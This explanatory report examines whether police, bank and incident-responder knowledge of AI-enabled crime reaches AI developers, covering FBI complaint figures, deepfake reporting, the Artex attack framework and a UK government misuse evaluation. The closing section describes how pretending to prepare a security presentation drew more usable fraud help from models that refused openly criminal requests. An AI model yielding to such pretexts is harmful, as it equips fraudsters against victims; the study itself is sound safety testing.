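# Do police and incident responders' reports of AI-enabled crime reach AI developers?

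## Who sees AI-enabled crime and who can change a model

AI-enabled crime is crime in which the offender used an artificial intelligence system for part of the work, such as writing messages to a victim, cloning a voice or writing malware. Much of it is old crime, such as romance scams, committed with a new tool, and the same people deal with it as before: police, fraud teams at banks and payment firms, and computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the national or sectoral bodies that handle cyber incidents. But the tool usually belongs to a company that has some control over it. The company can train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, or close the account of a customer who misuses a voice generator. How well it does this depends partly on how much it knows about the crimes, and much of that knowledge starts with the people who meet the victims.

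### Two partial views

A bank's fraud team sees the amount of the payment, the account that received it, and the customer's explanation of how it happened. Police hear the same explanation and sometimes obtain the offender's computer, which can hold evidence of AI use. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) acted as a suspect using a Windows computer. They entered requests about phishing emails and doctored documents, deleted the chats, then searched the disk and memory with common forensic tools. They recovered chat history and other traces of use. CERTs see malware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experimental malware contacts an AI service while running and requests new code that will evade antivirus software. An analyst who examines such malware may find the access token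 that identifies the user's account to the AI service.

AI companies can hold very personal information about their users that still leaves out the crime itself. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists what the maker of ChatGPT collects, including names, contact details, payment information, transaction history, and the prompts and files that users put in. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a threat report (a developer's published account of misuse that it found and stopped), describes a scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports that put an estimated final payment beside each target's name. OpenAI could read those reports but could not confirm that any money had arrived, because its main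 evidence was what the scammers had typed. A victim's bank would have seen the transfers but not the prompts.

### Developers, hosts and what they can change

A developer trains a model and decides what safeguards it has. A host runs models for others, including models it did not train, and can cut off the accounts of customers who misuse them. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, makes a similar distinction between the organisations that build AI technology and the platforms that host it. OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs are both developers and hosts. A host that runs another company's model usually has no say in how that company trained it. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot monitor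 or withdraw the copies.

A safeguard is anything that makes misuse harder. The most fundamental is training the model to refuse a kind of request, which affects every user but generally has to wait for a new version. A classifier, a separate program that scans prompts or outputs and flags or blocks the bad ones, is quicker to adjust. Developers can also ban accounts, check identities, and limit who gets the riskier functions. ElevenLabs states on its *Safety* page that it vets customers at sign-up, blocks the cloning of celebrities' and other high-risk voices, and requires technical verification for its professional cloning tool. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's team bans the accounts it catches and uses its findings to change classifiers, policies and product safeguards.

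### Which information helps with which safeguard

A signal is any information about AI-enabled crime that could help a developer or host act. Different signals are useful for different purposes.

A trend report describes a pattern across many cases, such as "Callers are imitating company owners and asking bookkeepers for urgent payments", and names no offender or account. A developer can't use it to ban an account, but can use it to decide what to train a model to refuse, what a classifier should look for, or which function needs an identity check. A case report concerns one offender, victim or incident. If it has enough detail to identify the account, the developer can ban the account and learn exactly how someone got round a safeguard that its engineers thought was working.

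Technical indicators are traces that a machine can check, such as an access token, a web domain, an email address or a file fingerprint. They are the easiest signals to act on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malware that relies on an outside AI host is easy to disrupt once the host suspends the attacker's account. A token recovered from the malware identifies that account. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Identical copies produce the same code, so a company can block known abuse images without keeping the images itself. Most indicators go out of date, however. An offender can replace a domain or an email address in minutes, and a company learns very little about the offender's method by blocking the old one.

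### From crime to safeguard

For something that a bank or a police force knows to change a model, eight things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the crime.
2. Someone recognises that the offender used AI.
3. Someone identifies the model or service.
4. Someone records these facts.
5. Whoever holds the record sends it to a body that can pass it on.
6. The developer or host receives it.
7. The developer or host changes a safeguard.
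8. The person who reported the crime hears what happened.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for the public databases that collect AI incidents. That funnel ends when an incident enters the database, but here the information also has to get into a company and back out.

Losses compound from one step to the next. If each of the first seven steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 8 crimes in 100 would lead to a changed safeguard. The 70% is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real rates. Losing this many cases might not matter much for a trend report, since a developer can learn that scammers imitate company owners from eight cases nearly as well as from a hundred. It matters a great deal for bans, because every lost case can leave an offender's account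 open.

In an invented example, a bookkeeper at a small building firm gets a voicemail that sounds like the owner, who is travelling, asking her to pay a new supplier $48,000 before noon. She then gets a call in the same voice, and she pays. That evening the real owner calls and knows nothing about the supplier. The bookkeeper contacts the bank the next morning.

So the bank knows about the attack, but it probably wouldn't if she had become suspicious and hung up, because most failed attacks go unreported. Official bodies learn of even fewer cases. Mengesha and colleagues cite old US survey research in which only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

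The bookkeeper tells the fraud team that it was the owner's voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants in listening tests took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time, and correctly called a voice AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A team that relies on her account alone may log an ordinary impersonation or start to suspect the owner. Software can help, but the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that many banks' workflows cannot analyse large volumes of voice data in real time, and telephone lines degrade the sounds that detectors rely on. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) tested a fairly simple detector built on 36 acoustic features. Its equal error rate, which is its error rate when set to miss fakes and flag real speech at the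 same rate, rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on audio that had gone through a type of compression absent from its training. In the invented case, the bank can test the voice only because the bookkeeper kept the voicemail. An analyst runs it through a detector, and the result is "probably synthetic".

The analyst now needs to know whose software made the voice. Laboratory results are very good. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, trained a system to distinguish 110 classes of speech generator, and it named the right class for 99.76% of test clips. When set to flag 95% of clips from generators it had never encountered, it wrongly flagged only about 2% of clips from familiar ones. But they left recordings from real conditions, and offenders who deliberately disguise the source, to future work. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) describes a limit that better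 accuracy will not remove, which is that investigators cannot realistically expect to have samples from every generator in existence. If the system can only label a clip's generator as unfamiliar, they still don't know which company to contact.

It is easier to use the companies' own detection tools. ElevenLabs offers a public classifier that checks whether a clip came from its software, and the invented voice company has one too. The analyst uploads the voicemail and gets a match. If none of these tools had matched, the voicemail could have come from a company without a classifier, or from an open-weight model on the scammer's own laptop.

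Whether a fact gets recorded depends on whether the form has a place for it and whether a busy person fills it in. US banks file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. In an alert on deepfake fraud, FinCEN (2024) asked banks to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in those reports, which lets officials find such cases with a search. The key term does not identify a product, though, so the analyst has to type the voice company's name into the narrative, as she does in the example.

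Her report goes to FinCEN, not to an AI company. Other collecting points exist or are planned. In June 2026 the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced a Policing AI Threat Hub to lead the national police response to AI-enabled crime. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which member organisations exchange threat information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes an ISAC for frontier AI and suggests smaller projects to fill in while no central body exists. A report can stop at any of these places because nobody there is responsible for passing it to a developer, so the invented analyst also fills in the voice company's public report form and attaches the voicemail.

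Sending a report to an AI developer does not guarantee that the right person reads it. A web form may feed a customer-support queue whose staff have never handled a fraud case. Anthropic says its leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. The partners may include banks and police, but the company does not name them. Police may also struggle to get data back from a developer. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a request to identify the user account unambiguously. A detective who has only a scam letter cannot do that, and OpenAI may be the only party able to work out which account produced it.

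In the example, the form reaches an investigator, who finds the clip in the company's logs and closes the account. The scammer opens another with a different card. The company adds an identity check only after two months and several dozen similar reports, requiring anyone cloning a voice to read aloud a sentence shown on the screen. A real company might well have stopped at closing the account. Tighter rules also catch honest customers, as ElevenLabs concedes about its own safeguards, and offenders can go elsewhere. OpenAI finds that they may use different AI models at different points in the same operation.

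A bank that reports a crime to an AI developer could easily get an automatic thank-you email and never hear about the ban or new check that followed. Anthropic undertakes to share what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", but does not promise an answer to whoever sent the tip. An analyst who hears nothing has little reason to spend twenty minutes on the next form, and cannot learn which details would have made the first one more useful.

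### What counts as proof

In the invented case, the report reached the company and led to a ban and a new check. To an outsider it would still look like a failure, because the bank's file contains no result and the company's records of the ban and the check perhaps don't mention the bank.

Strong evidence that a report led a company to act would include records of when the company received the information and what it did afterwards. The evidence is stronger still if the company confirms that the report prompted the action, because its own monitoring might have caught the same account that week. An incident from January 2024 comes close to this standard. After a fake recording of President Biden's voice circulated, the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop analysed the audio and concluded that someone had made it with ElevenLabs' technology. According to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans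 account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings and suspended the user's account once it had traced the clip. The order of events fits, but it comes from one unnamed source, and ElevenLabs would not comment on specific incidents.

A public alert that a developer might have read is weak evidence that police reports reach developers. The FBI warned the public about fraudsters who posed as lawyers and offered to recover scam victims' losses. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts behind the same scam and mentions the FBI's alert in its write-up, but doesn't say what first led its investigators to those accounts. They may have started from the alert, or found it later while looking for signs of harm.

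A lack of public evidence doesn't show whether reports of AI-enabled crime reach developers, because even extensive sharing could leave little public record. Banks owe their customers confidentiality, and police protect open investigations. A developer that announces exactly which pattern its classifier now catches also tells offenders what to avoid.

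## What complaint, fraud and incident records say about AI

In April 2026 the FBI published its first figures on AI in complaints about online crime. They come from its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where victims in any country can file a report. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which the FBI classed 22,364 (2.2%) as AI-related. Losses in those complaints came to about $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total.

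Victims reported losing $632 million to AI-related investment fraud, which was 71% of all AI-related losses but only 7.3% of the roughly $8.6 billion they lost to investment fraud of every kind. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently. It also describes fake "investment clubs" that recruit with AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives.

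The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud involves large losses with or without AI, about $118,500 per complaint, and it makes up a much larger share of AI-related complaints than of the rest. The higher average therefore does not show that AI doubles the amount scammers take.

The AI share varies a good deal from crime to crime:

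| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
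| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for scams, by email or phone, that trick a company into sending a payment to the wrong account. The invented voice-cloning case involving the bookkeeper would probably fall into this category.

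These shares are rough, and the true shares for some crimes could be quite different. Each complaint has only one crime type, yet the AI-related complaints in the FBI's breakdown add up to 13,496, which leaves 8,868 unaccounted for. The breakdown of all complaints also falls about 240,000 short of its total. The FBI doesn't explain either gap.

### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts, who review complaints and add details such as the crime type, presumably add this label too. The figure of 22,364 is therefore the number of complaints that mention AI, not the number of crimes in which the offender used it. The FBI sometimes writes as if the two were the same, for example when it gives the losses from "BEC scams involving AI".

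Whether a complaint mentions AI depends largely on what the victim chooses to write. IC3's complaint form has boxes for the type of cryptocurrency the victim sent, the brand of gift card and the name of any cryptocurrency ATM, but its text doesn't mention AI, and it has no box for the AI service the offender used. A victim who suspects a cloned voice has to volunteer this, most likely in the incident description, which is limited to 3,500 characters.

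*Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a US Department of Justice (DOJ) tip sheet for victims, says that the most important information is about the transactions and the scammer's contact details, and that extensive detail about the scam "narrative" is not helpful. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants their money back, because the FBI can sometimes freeze stolen funds if it learns quickly where they went. But a victim who follows it may well leave out details that suggest AI was used, such as that the caller sounded exactly like her son.

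She also keeps the recording of the call. IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the center accepts no attachments and that victims should keep their evidence in case an investigating agency wants it. So an IC3 analyst who reads "they cloned my son's voice" has no clip to run through a detector, and can't check the claim or find out whose software produced the voice. IC3 also tells victims that it won't update them on the status of the investigation, so the last of the eight steps from crime to safeguard can't happen through this channel.

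The FBI's annual report lists the ten ransomware variants that victims reported most often, starting with Akira and Qilin, and counts 63 new ones that the FBI identified through IC3. The report's section on AI refers only to general types of tool, such as "chat generators" and voice cloning. Ransomware is easier to identify because the gangs usually identify themselves in a note, while a scam email doesn't include the name of the chatbot used to write it.

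### Why the count can be too low and too high

The count may be too low because victims often can't tell that AI was used. In listening tests by Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices usually fooled even people who knew they were taking part in a test. AI-written messages are harder still to detect, since a competent email from a chatbot looks like a competent email from a person.

The figures by crime type offer some support for the idea that victims notice fake faces and voices but miss AI-written text. Phishing, which relies heavily on written messages, has the lowest AI share of complaints in the table. Investment fraud has the highest, and its victims may later learn that a celebrity's endorsement was fake. Phishers may instead have less use for AI, though that seems unlikely given how much they write.

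AI-related complaints make up 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 or over and 2.7% of those from people aged 17 or under. Older victims may be less likely to recognise AI or to think of mentioning it. The gap may also reflect differences in the crimes they report, since extortion is by far the most common complaint in the younger group, while phishing and tech support scams are the most common in the older group.

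The FBI's own argument for an undercount is weaker. It compares $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and treats the gap as proof that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* repeated the FBI's view that the figures could be too low. The FBI may be right, but the gap could also exist because most investment scammers didn't use AI.

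The count can also be too high, though this has received much less attention. Some victims only guess that AI was involved. After a year of news stories about deepfakes, a person who has lost $20,000 to a convincing voice on a bad line might well write "it must have been AI", and nobody has to check. Other complaints mention AI for reasons unrelated to the offender's tools. A scammer who sells a fake "AI trading bot" may have written every message himself, but a victim who describes the bot still mentions AI, as does one who writes "I asked ChatGPT and it told me this was a scam". IC3's analysts may remove some of these complaints, but all of them meet the published definition. Complaints about trading bots could add a lot to the reported AI losses, because investment fraud accounts for so much of the total.

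A small calculation shows how much depends on these errors. Let *p* be the true share of complaints in which the offender used AI, *r* the chance that a victim of such a crime mentions AI, and *f* the chance that a victim of any other crime mentions it anyway. Then:

share of complaints that mention AI = (*p* × *r*) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*)

The left side is 2.2%. Suppose one in ten victims of an AI-enabled crime mentions AI, so *r* is 10%. If no other victims mention it, offenders used AI in 22% of the cases. If 1% of the other victims mention it, that share falls to about 13%, and if 2% do, it falls to 2.5%. These mention rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. But crimes without AI may be far more numerous, so even a low rate of false mentions among them can offset many missed cases in the estimate.

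The FBI could estimate *r* and *f* better without changing the form. It could draw a few hundred complaints at random, including ones that don't mention AI, ask the victims for their messages and recordings, and have specialists examine them. This would work better for voices and video than for text, and some cases would remain undecided, but the estimates would still be much better than any based on the annual report.

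### What a developer could do with the FBI's figures

An AI developer can use the annual report to see trends in AI-related crime and the losses from each type. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of AI-related losses, and "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, for a little over $5 million. A company deciding where to assign fraud investigators could reasonably start with investment scams. It could train a classifier to detect a single customer running hundreds of conversations that promise returns on cryptocurrency. The classifier would have to recognise the pitch rather than the wording, because the FBI describes conversations that look different to each victim.

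AI developers can't do much with these figures because they aren't broken down by product. OpenAI can't learn whether scammers prefer ChatGPT, and ElevenLabs can't learn how many of the cloned voices were made with its tools. The figures also don't show how many offenders used open-weight models, which people can run without an account that the developer could close. If half the AI-related complaints involved offenders running such models on their own computers, better account checks at the big companies wouldn't prevent those crimes.

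The figures are also published too late and are too coarse to show whether a safeguard works. A complaint from January 2025 didn't appear in the statistics until April 2026. The FBI didn't record the AI label in earlier years, so the 2025 figures can't be compared with earlier ones. If a voice company introduced an identity check halfway through the year and fraud using its product fell sharply, the national total might hardly change.

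The complaints contain far more detail than the report. IC3 collects suspects' phone numbers, email addresses and websites, and the payment details can include cryptocurrency wallets. A developer could compare a scammer's email address with the addresses its customers signed up with. It could also search recent prompts for the web address of a fake trading site, since scammers sometimes paste their own material into a chatbot to translate or improve it. A match would be a good starting point for an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the account holder committed the fraud, because a suspicious victim might paste the same address.

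IC3's rules seem to allow the FBI to share complaint information with AI developers. The privacy notice on IC3's complaint form lets the FBI disclose information to a private organisation when that is necessary to get the organisation's information or cooperation. The FBI also shares technical indicators with industry in other areas. In April 2025 it published a list of web domains associated with users of LabHost, a service that supplied criminals with phishing kits. It could plausibly produce a similar list for AI companies. It is unclear from the annual report whether the FBI already sends them something similar in private.

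### Bank reports with a deepfake label

Banks might produce better data because their staff fill in these forms for a living. FinCEN tried to use this experience in November 2024 by introducing a key term for suspicious activity reports about deepfake fraud.

A bank employee has to add the key term to a report after deciding that a deepfake probably played a part, so a customer's mention of ChatGPT isn't enough. The bank may also hold the evidence. Much of FinCEN's alert concerns fraudsters who use fake identity documents, photos or video to open accounts, and in those cases the bank has the image and can examine it repeatedly. It is therefore far better placed to judge whether AI was used than an IC3 analyst reading a victim's recollection of a phone call.

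The label is for deepfakes, so a six-month romance scam conducted through chatbot-written messages may not qualify. Employees also have to know about the key term and remember to use it, possibly a year or two after the alert circulated in their office. The number of labelled reports could therefore rise because deepfakes became more common or because a few large banks trained their staff, and it could fall because deepfakes improved enough to go undetected.

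The labelled reports would be easy to count, but the total would be little more useful to a developer than the FBI's. The useful details are in the narratives, where an analyst may have recorded which tool made the image or how the fraudster fooled the camera check. The law keeps individual reports secret, so an AI company can't ask for those narratives. FinCEN could partly solve this with a short list of key terms, such as separate ones for a fake document, a fake face on live video and a cloned voice. A company that sells voice cloning would learn much more from a monthly count of cloned-voice reports than from a single figure for deepfakes.

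### Japan's surge in breach reports

Incident responders work faster than crime statisticians. Japanese companies, for example, must tell the Personal Information Protection Commission about a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Reports of leaks through unauthorised access rose from 166 in April 2026 to 303 in September, according to the commission's table of recent trends, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. There were 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the previous fiscal year.

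The commission's table sorts the reports by how many people each leak affected and has no column for AI. Other sources link the breaches to AI, but only tentatively. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office has raised the possibility that attackers used AI to research and break into their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) goes a little further, describing AI help as the suspected cause of many of the breaches, but it doesn't say who suspects this or on what evidence.

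The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. The commission warns that when one company handles data for another, both may report the same event. On November 13 attackers breached KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, and the leaks affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If every one of those companies filed a report, that single attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October. The KARTE breach happened too late to explain the October figures, but smaller incidents of the same kind could account for part of them.

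The count is low partly because it leaves out the financial and telecommunications industries, which report to other authorities, and partly because it is preliminary. In 197 of the 830 October reports, the number of people affected was still unknown.

Japan has the opposite problem from the FBI. Its companies have a legal duty to report, and the surge was visible within weeks, but the published figures contain nothing about the attackers' tools. An AI company that read them would learn that something had changed in October and that AI might be the reason, but not whether its own model was involved. The commission could ask companies what signs of AI, if any, they found. Many would not know three days after discovering a breach, so the question would probably belong in the fuller report that follows.

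### The British warning

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more definite about AI. Its November 24 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs that let an AI model carry out a break-in step by step, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Security professionals built them to test their clients' defences, and criminals have adopted them.

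Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC had enough reports from victims to describe the rise, name the framework behind much of it and publish advice. Collecting reports this way reveals a trend far sooner than an annual count of complaints does.

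The framework, called Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. Its name doesn't identify which AI model was used, because a framework supplies the tools and instructions, and the attacker connects it to a model. In the passages that Martin quotes, the NCSC describes the models only in general terms, as "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a program uses a company's model, and the resellers sell access to it without permission.

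For AI companies, the most important distinction in the warning is between attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines and those who buy resold access. A developer can't cut off the first group. Resold access runs through somebody's account, which the company hosting the model can close if it learns which one it is. The company may also find hundreds of other criminals behind the same reseller. Martin's account doesn't give the proportion of attackers in each group. If most used resold access, reports from incident responders could do a lot of good at a handful of companies, but if most used open models, the reports would mainly help developers decide what to leave out of their next release.

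The NCSC wrote its post for the people under attack. The subtitle is about protecting "your organisation", and much of the advice is that the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, so ordinary good practice still works. An AI company's abuse team could also read it and learn to look for customers who run Artex, but the team would need more specific information to find them.

### The FBI's December warning

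On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned more specifically that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order by President Trump. Anyone searching the FBI's alerts for AI will now need to use both terms.

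The warning shows how investigators recognise AI from an attacker's behaviour when nobody has told them it was used. The FBI's signs include very fast decisions, quick changes to a request that has just failed, and immediate use of any password the attacker discovers. Artex can also leave more specific traces, such as the word "artex" in file names or in the user agent, a short label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. One example was "artex-auth-pentest".

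These signs are not foolproof. An ordinary script can also send requests quickly, and the FBI notes that a rapid burst of queries may come from Artex or from other AI tools. Attackers can change the user agent, and some disguise it with reassuring words such as "authorized". Incident responders are therefore likely to identify careless users of Artex but miss some who are more careful. Still, they base their judgement on logs that they can recheck, unlike a victim's impression of a voice.

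The warning also lists 102 IP addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). These are technical indicators that identify internet connections, and the FBI intends them for organisations defending their networks. Its advice is also about defence. It recommends cutting off stolen passwords automatically, keeping internal systems off the open internet, and requiring human approval before an AI tool that reads outside emails can make payments.

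An AI host could still check whether any customer had called its models from one of these addresses, and then look at what that customer was doing, though the FBI doesn't mention this use. The FBI warns that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one used in an attack in October might belong to an innocent business by December. The host would also find nothing if the attacker broke into targets from one machine and called the AI model from another, as may happen. But the check would take little work, and a match from the week of the attack would be well worth investigating.

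The technical details and indicators in the warning name Artex but no AI model and no company that hosts one. The FBI may still know which model and host were involved. It based its description of Artex on victims' reports and its own investigations, and it describes scripts found on the attackers' infrastructure, including some for trying large numbers of passwords. Investigators who could read those scripts may also have seen which model the framework was calling, and perhaps the access token for it. If they did, a public announcement would have been the wrong place to disclose it, because the attackers would have read it too. A phone call to the host would have worked better and left no public trace.

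## What police and security practitioners say about passing information on

Investigators' phone calls to AI companies leave no public record, but researchers can ask investigators what they know and whom they tell. The main British study of how police are coping with AI-enabled crime is *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), a policy report from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its lead author was Joe Burton, a professor of international security at Lancaster University. The team spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*.

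The researchers concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but was accelerating, particularly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes them as saying that the country's police forces are "not adequately equipped" to stop or investigate such crimes.

The Alan Turing Institute's proposals included having police systematically log which AI tools criminals misuse, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025). This is reasonable evidence that British police often failed to record the AI product involved in a crime, since the institute would hardly have asked for such logging if most forces already did it. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the available incident reports also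 rarely specify which model the offender used (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026).

Interviews are a good way to find gaps like this one, because the people who fill in the forms know what the forms leave out, but a poor way to measure how often reports reach AI developers. A detective who complains that AI companies never reply may have written to them only twice, and another may have a useful contact at one of the companies but prefer not to tell a researcher. To measure the rate, someone would have to take, say, 200 police files that name an AI product and ask each company whether it had heard of the case. CETaS didn't attempt this, and its interviews ended by March 2025, so they can't show what police have done since.

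### The proposed AI Crime Taskforce

The study's main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Cyber Crime Unit of the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, would fund it. The taskforce would collect data from police across the country, keep a central database of misused AI tools, and act as a single point of contact.

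Suppose three police forces each investigate a romance scam and find the same obscure face-swapping app on a suspect's laptop. Each force would have only one odd case, but the taskforce would have all three, which is enough to justify contacting the app's developer. The developer would benefit too, because it would hear from one team it knows and wouldn't have to check whether emails from dozens of forces were genuine.

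The proposal is much clearer about how information would get into the taskforce than how it would get out. The taskforce would work with "industry partners" on ways to make AI harder for criminals to adopt, which could mean anything from phoning a developer on the day police identify an account to holding a meeting twice a year.

The more definite route to developers is through model testing. The NCA would write regular intelligence assessments of how criminals misuse AI, and model testers would use them to decide what to test, aiming to make models less likely to comply with criminal requests. The assessments would describe trends, not the details of a particular scammer's account. CETaS also urged AISI to make fraud an immediate priority.

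### What followed

The NCA told The Stack that it would closely examine the recommendations. It also pointed to Alex Murray, an NCA director and the first national policing lead for AI, who was overseeing a strategy on how criminals and police use AI.

Six months later, in October 2025, an MP asked the Ministry of Justice about its progress on a collective response to AI-enabled crime. The government replied that a group of senior people from the police, prosecution service, courts and prisons was "actively considering" the risks and a response, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It mentioned working closely with the AI sector but did not mention a taskforce.

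As of late 2026, there still seems to be no body called the AI Crime Taskforce. The nearest equivalent is the Policing AI Threat Hub, part of a larger programme called PoliceAI that is otherwise mostly about police using AI themselves. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes the programme as a plan to speed up investigations, automate paperwork and potentially free 3,000 officers for frontline work. It is unclear whether the hub will maintain the database CETaS wanted.

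The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* also created an Online Crime Centre, where public bodies and companies are supposed to share data and act together against online fraud. The NCA leads it alongside the Home Office. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, says the centre has a budget of £31 million and that its private participants come from financial services, telecoms, technology and cybersecurity. "Technology" could include AI developers, but the firm says the centre targets the accounts, websites and phone numbers that fraudsters use, and a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that list.

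*Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?*, from another law firm, CMS, calls it an open question whether the centre can share data efficiently and legally. It also notes that the Home Office plans to ask for evidence on what stops organisations from sharing. So the government set up the centre before settling what the participants could tell one another.

Police and technology companies can work together quickly when they agree on the target. In October 2026 the National Crime Agency brought more than 100 people to London for four days to tackle fraud groups operating across Africa. They came from 15 law enforcement agencies and 15 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, according to the agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud*. The crackdown led to almost 30 arrests and the removal of 3.7 million online profiles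 and accounts.

All three of those companies also develop AI models. An investigator who learned that week that a scam group was using one of their chatbots could have told an employee of that company in person. But the employee might not have been able to reach the people who maintain the chatbot's safeguards, because the team that removes fake profiles may have little contact with them.

### How police knowledge gets into model tests

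The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced in February 2025 that AISI would have a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. This was a month before the CETaS report appeared, so the team was not a response to that report. In July, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was still advertising for someone to lead its criminal misuse work.

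The study by Mai and colleagues, all of them at AISI, is the best public example of police knowledge entering a test of AI models. It worked like this:

1. The researchers divided a fraud into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and marked where a chatbot might help. Police and policy officials compared this with their own experience and suggested changes.
2. With their advice, the researchers chose three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft.
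3. The researchers wrote 12 requests for each test, two per stage. The police and officials checked that the requests resembled what real offenders would ask.
4. The same kinds of experts helped write two six-point scales, one for how ready-to-use an answer was and one for how far it went beyond what a web search would find. They also graded sample answers, which the researchers used to choose an AI grader.
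5. The researchers ran the tests on 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, for a total of 20,088 evaluations.
6. AISI published the scores for each model. It held back the requests and detailed scales, which verified researchers can ask for.

Only 5.6% of the answers contained material that a criminal could use immediately. The figure was 22.5% for two open-weight models that other people had modified to remove their safeguards. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these numbers are a poor guide to what criminals can get from a chatbot in late 2026. The tests also covered only text, but much of the AI-related fraud that people report involves fake images and video.

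The comparison between honest and disguised requests is more useful to a developer. Each test asked for the same information in two ways. In one the user admitted to planning a crime, and in the other the user claimed, for example, to be preparing a security presentation. The disguise raised the average score for ready-to-use answers by 0.86 points on the six-point scale. It made the biggest difference for identity theft, where the models refused nearly every openly criminal request but gave more information to a supposed researcher. A developer can learn from this that its model relies too much on stated intentions and that its safeguards need to consider a whole conversation, which Mai and colleagues recommend working on.

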